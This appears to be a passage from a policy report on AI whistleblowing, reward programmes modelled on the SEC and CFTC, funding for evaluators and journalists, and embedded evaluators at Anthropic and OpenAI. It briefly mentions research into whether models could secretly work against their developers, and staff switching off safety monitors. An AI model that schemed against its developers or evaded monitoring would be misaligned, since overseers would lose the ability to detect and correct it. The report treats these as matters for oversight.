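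Rules against insider threats, such as those in the Senate bill S. 5601, could also expose whistleblowers. Companies look for spies and thieves by watching for large downloads, unusual searches and contact with outsiders, and a whistleblower gathering evidence may do all three. OpenAI's search for the source of the Astra leak, which ended in three dismissals, shows that such an inquiry can easily reach people who deal with outside evaluators. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act lists telling an outside evaluator as a protected disclosure.

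A company can investigate theft without punishing protected reports if the rules exempt those reports and bar investigators from reading employees' messages to regulators and lawyers. Better whistleblower protection could also improve security. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers employees who report weaknesses that would let a foreign government steal a model, and those employees may know about such a weakness before any monitoring system detects it.

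## Would paying whistleblowers work for AI safety?

Laws against retaliation can at best restore what a whistleblower has lost, and someone with unvested shares might not get even that. Reward programmes go further by paying people for useful information, usually with a share of the resulting penalty. American agencies have run them for years in finance and public contracting, but no country appears to have set one up for AI safety.

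### How the SEC pays for tips

Congress created the best-known programme at the SEC in 2010, after the financial crisis. A whistleblower who wants a reward has to:

1. voluntarily give the SEC original information, which roughly means something from the person's own knowledge or analysis that the agency did not already have;
2. wait while the SEC investigates and wins a case with penalties of more than $1 million;
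3. apply for an award and show that the information helped;
4. wait again for a payment of 10% to 30% of whatever the SEC has collected.

The SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund that is refilled by penalties, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Changes Whistle-Blower Award Rules to Boost Tipster Payouts* (2022). The awards can be very large. Grunewald's *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (2025) describes the case of Merrill Lynch, a brokerage that used billions of dollars of its customers' money for its own trading. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle the case in 2016, and in 2018 the SEC gave three anonymous insiders $83 million, or 20% of the settlement.

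The SEC makes only a few dozen whistleblower awards in most years. In fiscal 2024 it received about 24,980 tips and awarded roughly $255 million to 47 people. In fiscal 2025 it awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275 claimants. The number of recipients hardly changed, so the total fell because awards were smaller. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) offers closer scrutiny of claims as one explanation, but a few large cases can also change the total sharply. In April 2026, a single award of more than $50 million nearly matched the total for fiscal 2025. Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) takes this as a sign of recovery, though the article is promoting whistleblowing to potential clients.

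The average award in fiscal 2025 was about $1.25 million, less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI. The typical award was probably much smaller, because a few large ones pull up the average.

Whistleblowers also have to trust the agency to pay. In 2018 the SEC proposed giving itself more freedom to cut large awards. Commissioner Kara Stein voted against the plan because it would let the agency reduce any award it thought too big, Whistleblowers Blog reported. The SEC changed its rules in 2020, and Constantine Cannon's *SEC Proposes Rule Amendments to Strengthen Whistleblower Program* describes the uncertainty this created for potential whistleblowers. In 2022 the agency gave up some of its discretion. An employee deciding whether to risk a career over a case that may take five years could reasonably wonder which rules would apply when it ended.

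The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, has tried to make its awards more predictable. Since October 2026 it has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% of the money the agency collects when that total is no more than about $16.66 million, for an award of up to $5 million. The presumption does not apply to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited unreasonably long to report it. National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that the rule could cover 82% of successful claims. The agency had been taking more than two years on average to process awards, according to CFTC's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026).

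The practice of paying whistleblowers is still spreading. In March 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, proposed detailed rules for a whistleblower programme covering money laundering and sanctions breaches, again with awards of 10% to 30% (InvestmentNews' *Treasury moves to formalize whistleblower payouts tied to financial crime tips* (2026)). The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, campaigned against the draft, warning that the rules would nullify the law they were meant to implement.

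### Suing on the government's behalf

In a *qui tam* suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered. The False Claims Act, the law behind the health-care rewards in Dyck and colleagues' study, has allowed these suits since 1863. The whistleblower files the complaint in secret so that the Justice Department can investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can usually carry on alone, for a larger share. Grunewald notes that about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered under the act in 2022 came from cases started by whistleblowers.

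The big advantage of a private suit is that an official who doesn't believe the whistleblower cannot end it just by ignoring it. The German regulator that sided with Wirecard against the *Financial Times* would have had less power to block one, although the US government can ask a court to dismiss such a suit.

The act helps only when somebody has cheated the government. A developer might be liable for lying about its safety tests to win a federal contract, but not for hiding the same results from the public. A federal judge in Florida ruled the act's private suits unconstitutional in 2024, and the government urged an appeals court to overturn the decision. Any AI law that relied on private suits could face the same challenge.

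### Do rewards expose more wrongdoing?

The best evidence that rewards help is still the gap between health care and other industries. In 2007, three years before Congress created the SEC's programme, Dyck and colleagues suggested extending rewards to corporate fraud more generally.

The results since then look good but are hard to interpret. By mid-2025 the SEC had paid whistleblowers $2.2 billion. Since no award can exceed 30% of the money collected, Grunewald infers that their information contributed to at least $7 billion in penalties. But this doesn't show how many of those cases the SEC would have found without them. He also cites research suggesting that the programme reduced fraud in financial reports, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance, though he concedes that few people have studied its effect on lawbreaking.

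Deterrence matters more for AI safety than for most financial crime, because a court can make a fraudster return money but no fine could undo an attack carried out with a stolen model. If executives run the safety tests they promised because an employee could earn a large reward for reporting that they hadn't, the programme has worked even if it never pays anyone.

The available evidence gives little support to the common objection that people who would have spoken up out of duty may stay quiet because a reward makes them feel like paid informers. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to have moral reasons for reporting, and money played a part for 27%, even though few of them could have claimed a reward. Beri and Baker also cite a study of pharmaceutical industry whistleblowers who had brought qui tam suits. These whistleblowers stood to gain a substantial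 share of the recovery, yet their three main motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

People tend to describe their own motives generously, and Beri and Baker tried to correct for this. A bigger problem is that studies of whistleblowers cannot include anyone who stayed silent because the reward put them off.

Rewards can also damage a whistleblower's credibility. An AI company could attack the motives of an employee hoping for $20 million, just as Wirecard attacked the motives of short sellers. Documents would matter even more for that employee than for a witness with nothing to gain.

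### Racing to the regulator

Most programmes pay only for information the government doesn't have, so they reward people for being first. This gives colleagues a reason to hurry when each might otherwise have waited for somebody else to speak.

Rewards also give employees a reason to skip their managers. If a programmer finds that a monitor has stopped working, the quickest remedy is usually to tell someone who can restart it, while a report to federal regulators could take months to have any effect. To encourage internal reporting, the SEC gives credit to people who raise a concern inside the company first, and they can still receive a reward if the company then reports itself.

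The Justice Department's 2024 pilot programme also puts pressure on the company. Debevoise explains that a company can generally avoid prosecution if it reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint and meets other conditions, even if the whistleblower reaches the department first. A similar programme could have shortened the delays of 2026. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for four weeks before telling Australia, and its executives might have moved faster if any employee who knew could have earned a reward by reporting it first. The deadline would have to be much shorter than 120 days for dangers that could spread within hours.

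### How large should a reward be?

Givati's papers of 2016 and 2017 are among the few in economics that try to work out the best size for a reward. A larger reward persuades people to report even when they have more to lose, but it also makes lying more attractive. Someone with a 1% chance of getting a false story past investigators would gain $3,000 on average from a $300,000 reward and $600,000 from a $60 million one. Programmes with very large rewards therefore need careful checks and real penalties for lying.

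The reward also has to stay below the penalty. Otherwise a company could break a rule on purpose, have a friend report it, and make a profit. With a fine of $10 million and a reward of 30% of the fine, the two would together lose $7 million. An employee could still profit by tricking an employer into a violation and reporting it, since the employer would pay the whole fine. Grunewald thinks this is extremely unlikely, and knows of no case in other successful programmes.

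Beri and Baker complain that economic models of this kind say little about why people report wrongdoing. They cite Heyes and Kapur (2009), who show that the best policy depends on those motives. If most AI employees who see a danger already want to report it but are held back by fear, a modest reward combined with confidentiality might achieve more than a huge reward.

### What would an AI employee stand to gain?

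Suppose a researcher has $2 million in equity and expects to lose all of it by reporting a concealed failure. The value of the reward, on average, is:

chance of an award × share of the penalty × penalty collected

The table uses an invented 20% chance and the usual share of 10% to 30%. It compares the maximum penalties in three measures, none of which currently offers a reward. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The original FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The EU's AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which the table assumes is $20 billion.

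| Maximum penalty | Reward if successful | Average value at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 | $20,000 to $60,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 90 days: $90 million | $9 million to $27 million | $1.8 million to $5.4 million |
| EU AI Act: $600 million | $60 million to $180 million | $12 million to $36 million |

A share of an SB 53 penalty would be worth at most 3% of what the researcher stands to lose. If California also copied the SEC's threshold, which requires a penalty of more than $1 million, the researcher would get nothing for a single violation. A share of a large EU fine could easily outweigh the loss, although regulators seldom impose the maximum.

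If a researcher has a 20% chance of success and would receive 20% of the penalty, the penalty would have to reach $50 million to make up for a certain loss of $2 million. If the researcher can report anonymously and the employer has only a 5% chance of identifying them, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and the penalty needed falls by a factor of 20, to $2.5 million.

Whistleblowers are harder to keep anonymous when AI agents do most of the work and only a few people know about a concealed failure. As more work is automated, regulators could therefore have to offer larger rewards for the same information.

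Delay also reduces the value of the reward. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $10 million award that arrives after ten years is worth about $3.9 million today, before tax and lawyers' fees. A researcher who has just lost their salary may not be able to wait that long, however large the award.

These sums include only money, but the decision to come forward is rarely purely financial. Most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers came forward with no prospect of a reward. For someone who already feels obliged to speak, a reward can make a difference without covering the whole loss.

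Linking the reward to the penalty also gives employees a reason to delay reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties, an employee who waited 90 days before reporting could earn up to 90 times as much as one who reported on the first day. The risk that someone else might report first limits the temptation to wait, but not if only one person knows about the violation. An AI programme could remove this incentive by basing the reward on the penalty that had built up by the day the whistleblower learned of the violation, or by setting a generous minimum reward for early reports.

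### Paying for reports of chip smuggling

Congress has come closest to an AI reward programme with a bill about chip exports. The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips used to train AI models, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report violations to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

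Chip smuggling suits a reward programme unusually well. The law is clear, and penalties can be huge because the goods are so valuable. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, so a $100 million shipment could lead to a $200 million fine and a reward of $20 million to $60 million. Warehouse workers, resellers and data-centre staff may all see the chips pass through, while BIS itself sees very little. When Grunewald wrote in 2025, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

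In Grunewald's most striking example, TechInsights, an outside research firm, found that a chip sold by the Chinese company Huawei seemed to have come from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC then reported this to American officials, but millions of chips had already shipped. He estimates that an insider who had reported it when only half of the chips had been made could have earned more than $150 million.

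The version of the bill that senators adopted, which appears in the Congressional Record (2026), has several features that an AI safety programme could copy:

- BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, open an investigation.
- People could report anonymously through a lawyer, though they might have to identify themselves to collect.
- Anyone seeking a reward would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury, and BIS could bar people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible.
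- Foreigners could qualify.
- There is no $1 million threshold.

Other features would transfer less well. The bill generally denies rewards to people who learned of a violation through their work at a firm that handles compliance or internal audits for the violator. That makes sense in accounting, where clients pay firms to find problems. A similar rule for AI could exclude the staff of testing firms such as Irregular, who may be the only outsiders to see a failure.

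The chip bill's exclusion has exceptions. One lets excluded people collect a reward if they told the company's compliance chief or their supervisor at least 120 days earlier. Another covers conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". An AI law would need to cover deaths and injuries as well, and set a much shorter wait.

Collecting fines may be the bill's biggest problem. Many smugglers are small resellers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia who have no American assets and couldn't pay a large fine. Since the reward is a share of what BIS collects, a whistleblower could expose a major smuggling ring and get nothing. Fines are easier to collect from frontier developers, because the leading American ones have their headquarters, staff and customers within reach of the courts.

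A new programme also needs money before its first tips lead to fines. BIS already collects fines each year, with a median of about $13 million since 1996, and Grunewald thinks this is enough to start the programme. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, the think tank where he works, predicts that the programme will pay for itself. An AI regulator would start without income from fines, so Congress would have to lend or give it the first few years' budget.

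After the Senate vote, the chip bill still had to pass the House. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) listed three other chip bills that senators had added to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The reward programme was not among them. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

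### Building a programme for AI

Beri and Baker have made the most detailed proposal for an AI whistleblower office. Their ten recommendations fall under five headings: rewards, protection, anonymity, tip processing, and messaging and advice. They propose paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty, perhaps the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays.

Staffing may matter as much as rewards. The office would need enough staff to sort good tips from bad ones, because people stop reporting if nothing seems to happen. A programme offering millions would also attract more determined forgers than the fake engineer Casey Newton caught, who had no reward to gain.

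Beri and Baker also want the office to advise people before they report. An engineer may not know whether an odd test result breaks any rule, and may be too distressed to think clearly. Other programmes started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them, so Beri and Baker suggest public endorsements and compulsory staff training. Foreign employees could receive S visas, which the United States gives to people who help investigators.

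Their thirty famous cases can show that fear and distrust are common, but not whether 10% or 30% is the right share, or how many more people would have come forward for money.

None of the main AI bills in Congress appears to include a reward for whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act imposes no fines that could pay for one, and Gitau and colleagues propose adding fines but not giving whistleblowers a share. A reward would have been easier to add to the FRONTIER Act, which already contained large penalties, but the July summary from Rep. Trahan's office doesn't list one.

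An AI employee may still qualify under an existing programme. A company that tells investors its models are safe while hiding test results that show otherwise could be committing securities fraud, and the SEC would pay for information about that. Debevoise reports that the agency has made companies' claims about AI an inspection priority, but that by March 2026 it had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership. The company must also have misled investors about something that mattered to them. An employee who reports that a model could help terrorists might not qualify if the company had never told investors anything about it.

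### When there is no fine to share

A whistleblower can't be paid a percentage of a penalty when the danger they reveal breaks no law. One alternative is a fixed payment, such as $2 million for information that reveals a serious hidden danger. The whistleblower would know the amount in advance and would not have to wait for a court case. Software companies already pay set amounts for security flaws through bug bounties, but they do so because they want to learn about the flaws. A company has no such reason to pay someone for revealing a danger that its executives already know about, so the money would have to come from elsewhere.

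Fixed payments remove an important safeguard against staged violations. When the reward is a fraction of a fine, people who stage a violation together lose money because the fine is larger than the reward, but they lose nothing if there is no fine. An employee could quietly switch off a safety monitor and let a friend report it for $2 million. Less dishonestly, a researcher could keep prodding a model until it did something alarming and present this as a discovery.

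Someone would also have to decide what counts as a serious danger. A regulator can check whether a company filed a report on time, but experts disagree about how worrying it is when a model writes down less of its reasoning. If the judges were too strict, few employees would risk reporting, and if they were too generous, employees would send them results that were merely odd.

The programme could avoid some of these problems by paying only for evidence that managers knew of a danger and hid it from people they had told otherwise, such as customers, evaluators or the board. Emails and test records can prove this concealment even if they can't settle how dangerous a model is. The programme would pay nothing over a monitor that someone had switched off unless managers also covered it up.

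Congress could also require developers to disclose serious dangers and fine them for failing to do so. A whistleblower could then be paid a share of the fine, even if the danger itself was legal. The FRONTIER Act's original version would have partly done this by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they used only internally. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is about the same as SB 53's, so an employee who reported a smaller danger would still get nothing unless there was also a fixed payment.

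## Who should pay for journalists, evaluators and whistleblower support?

A whistleblower reward arrives at the end of a successful case, if at all. Long before that, an employee may need a lawyer, a reporter needs a salary, and an evaluator needs staff who can read agents' logs. None of them can easily charge the people who benefit. Suppose an investigation costs $300,000 and prevents $50 million of harm, spread evenly over ten million people. The investigation is worth $5 to each person, but they benefit whether or not they pay, so most won't pay.

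AI companies are the richest potential funders, but their money is awkward to accept. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says that "the problem, as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model.

### Legal help for insiders

Lawyers often represent financial whistleblowers in return for a share of any award. An AI employee who reports a danger that no reward program covers has no award to share, so either donors have to pay the lawyer or the employee has to pay from savings.

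AIWI, the group that proposed amendments to the federal whistleblower bill, lets insiders ask outside experts questions anonymously. This helps people who have seen something odd but don't know whether it is serious. Psst.org offers an encrypted "safe" where insiders can deposit information. If several people deposit related accounts, its lawyers can connect them, so nobody has to come forward alone. But this requires at least two witnesses, and there may be only one if automation reduces the number of people involved in the work.

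Both groups also campaign. Karl Koch of AIWI, Psst.org co-founder Amber Scorah and Alex Turner wrote the October article about OpenAI's dismissals. They argue that a company policing itself shares only what it wants and hides the rest. A developer could use such articles to portray an insider's advisers as its opponents.

The National Whistleblower Center is older and covers all industries. One of its founders, Stephen Kohn, is also a partner in a law firm that represents whistleblowers seeking awards. He therefore knows the reward programmes well, but his firm would gain from the larger rewards the centre campaigns for.

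### Grants for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms and gives grants for individual stories. Its funders have included Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation and grades developers on safety. If a Tarbell fellow criticises a company, the company can therefore complain that its opponents paid for the article. Tarbell responds that its funders have no say in what its journalists write.

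The Pulitzer Center, which pays for reporting on many subjects, has supported investigations of AI since 2022 through its AI Accountability Network. An IBM-funded technology ethics laboratory at the University of Notre Dame was an early supporter of the network. The centre keeps donors out of editorial decisions.

Readers can check whether a published story is accurate, whoever paid for it, but they will find it harder to tell whether a funder's interests affected which stories reporters pursued. A funder worried about human extinction might prefer to support an investigation of escaped AI agents over one of biased hiring software, without ever asking to see a draft.

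### What evaluators live on

In August 2026 the evaluator METR announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. This rule probably costs it a lot of money, since many of those employees are rich and worried about AI. As worded, the rule does not cover investors or former employees.

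Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and tests AI models, publishes the amounts of its larger donations. Coefficient Giving gave it $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. He has moved his Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle to reduce the conflict of interest.

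Epoch has also taken money from a developer. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics. Epoch disclosed only after the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems and answers. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, but outsiders had been judging the score without knowing that OpenAI had that access.

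Conflicts like this are common among commercial testers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that companies that write private tests may have business relationships with the developers whose models they test. Goodfire is one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November, and its main audience there will be OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work.

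Free access creates a subtler problem of credibility. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frontier developers have used somewhat scary test results to their own advantage. The more such results look like company publicity, the less policymakers will trust them, even if the evaluator took no money.

### What happens when the inspected party pays?

Freedman (2026) argues that every other high-stakes industry has independent institutions, so that public safety does not depend on companies choosing to disclose problems. Finance has such institutions, but companies pay many of them, and the results have been poor.

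Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but in the early 1970s they began charging the borrowers. Moody's switched first and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the borrower, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

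Auditors face similar pressure. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. But companies still pay their auditors, and an auditor that exposes fraud may lose the client.

The best evidence that a different arrangement works comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. For those factories:

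- the regulator assigned auditors at random;
- a central fund paid them a fixed fee;
- other engineers repeated some of their measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

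The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. It is also easier to measure smoke a second time than an AI model's intentions. A regulator could get around this measurement problem by giving evaluators a model with a planted flaw and recording which of them found it.

### Developers, levies, governments or donors?

Developers can start paying immediately, which is a real advantage. They might also want an honest evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason for using outside assessors. That reason is strongest before a failure, because once a company has something embarrassing to hide, it would rather hire a lenient evaluator.

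A levy would take the same companies' money without letting them choose who receives it. If developers earned a hypothetical $100 billion a year in total, a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $100 million, more than all the commitments METR announced in August. The United States already funds its audit regulator through a levy on listed companies and brokers. But a levy fails if companies can choose between regulators that depend on it. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

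Governments can pay evaluators from taxes and give them legal powers that a charity lacks. Britain has given AISI about £66 million a year. But this funding depends on politicians, and a government that wants its country's companies to win a technology race may not welcome bad news about them.

Philanthropy lets evaluators investigate questions that neither companies nor governments would pay to have answered. But the field has few large donors. Coefficient Giving has funded both Epoch, an evaluator, and Tarbell, a source of journalism, so a change in its priorities could weaken both at once.

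A levy seems the best way to fund routine evaluations, provided that a public body assigns the evaluators, and donors seem the best source of funding for investigations that the public body does not want. However, a levy needs legislation, and the arrangements in place in 2026 are mostly voluntary.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies and give them access much like an employee's. Amodei also said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

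Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking, as of 5 October, strict control over publication. They feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Proposed precautions included having staff watch the evaluators work and stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

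On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, generally, the models' architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may criticise those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms are a clear improvement on those for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the test, as METR (2026) disclosed.

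Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group. Anthropic also describes a product that combines its Claude Code programming tool with Accenture's services for large companies.

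Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such ties. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding are not settled, and is discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own money.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could decline to invite it back.

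OpenAI gave its four assessors, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A team of six at Apollo has four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

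*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, one of the two researchers who exposed the takeover of the German wiki, complained to NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

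### Audits by law and by promise

The table compares these arrangements with the White House accord and the audits in the draft Great American AI Act.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who receives the findings | Can the public see them? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Anthropic and the public | Yes, with narrow redactions | Under way |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI and, in part, the public | Partly, after redactions | Agreements signed |
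| White House accord | The company | A committee of the company's board | No duty to publish | Auditors due by 31 December |
| Great American AI Act | The developer, from licensed organisations | The head of CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in | No duty to publish | Discussion draft |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give auditors much better access than OpenAI's agreements do. Large developers would have to provide unredacted records and access to systems and staff on request, subject to narrow limits that the auditor would describe in its report. A developer that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day. If an auditor learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to tell CAISI within seven days.

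The developer would still hire and pay the auditor, as borrowers do with rating agencies. To limit the conflict of interest, the draft would require auditors to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the industry. CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the draft would also protect auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Small non-profits might refuse the work without that protection, but it also removes one reason for auditors to be careful.

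Journalists would get little from these audits, because the draft exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. The audit rules would also expire after three years, so each developer would face only four or five audits, the first within a year and then one every six months.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would require evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to review developers regularly and report imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would also override state laws, possibly including SB 315, an Illinois law that provides for audits, although Anthropic has since said it will let states set standards for evaluators, according to Wiblin.

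Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but the accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the accord with a narrow audit that only its directors read.

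At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors who will check those controls are due to start. OpenAI has presented its November agreements as part of how it is keeping its promise under the accord.
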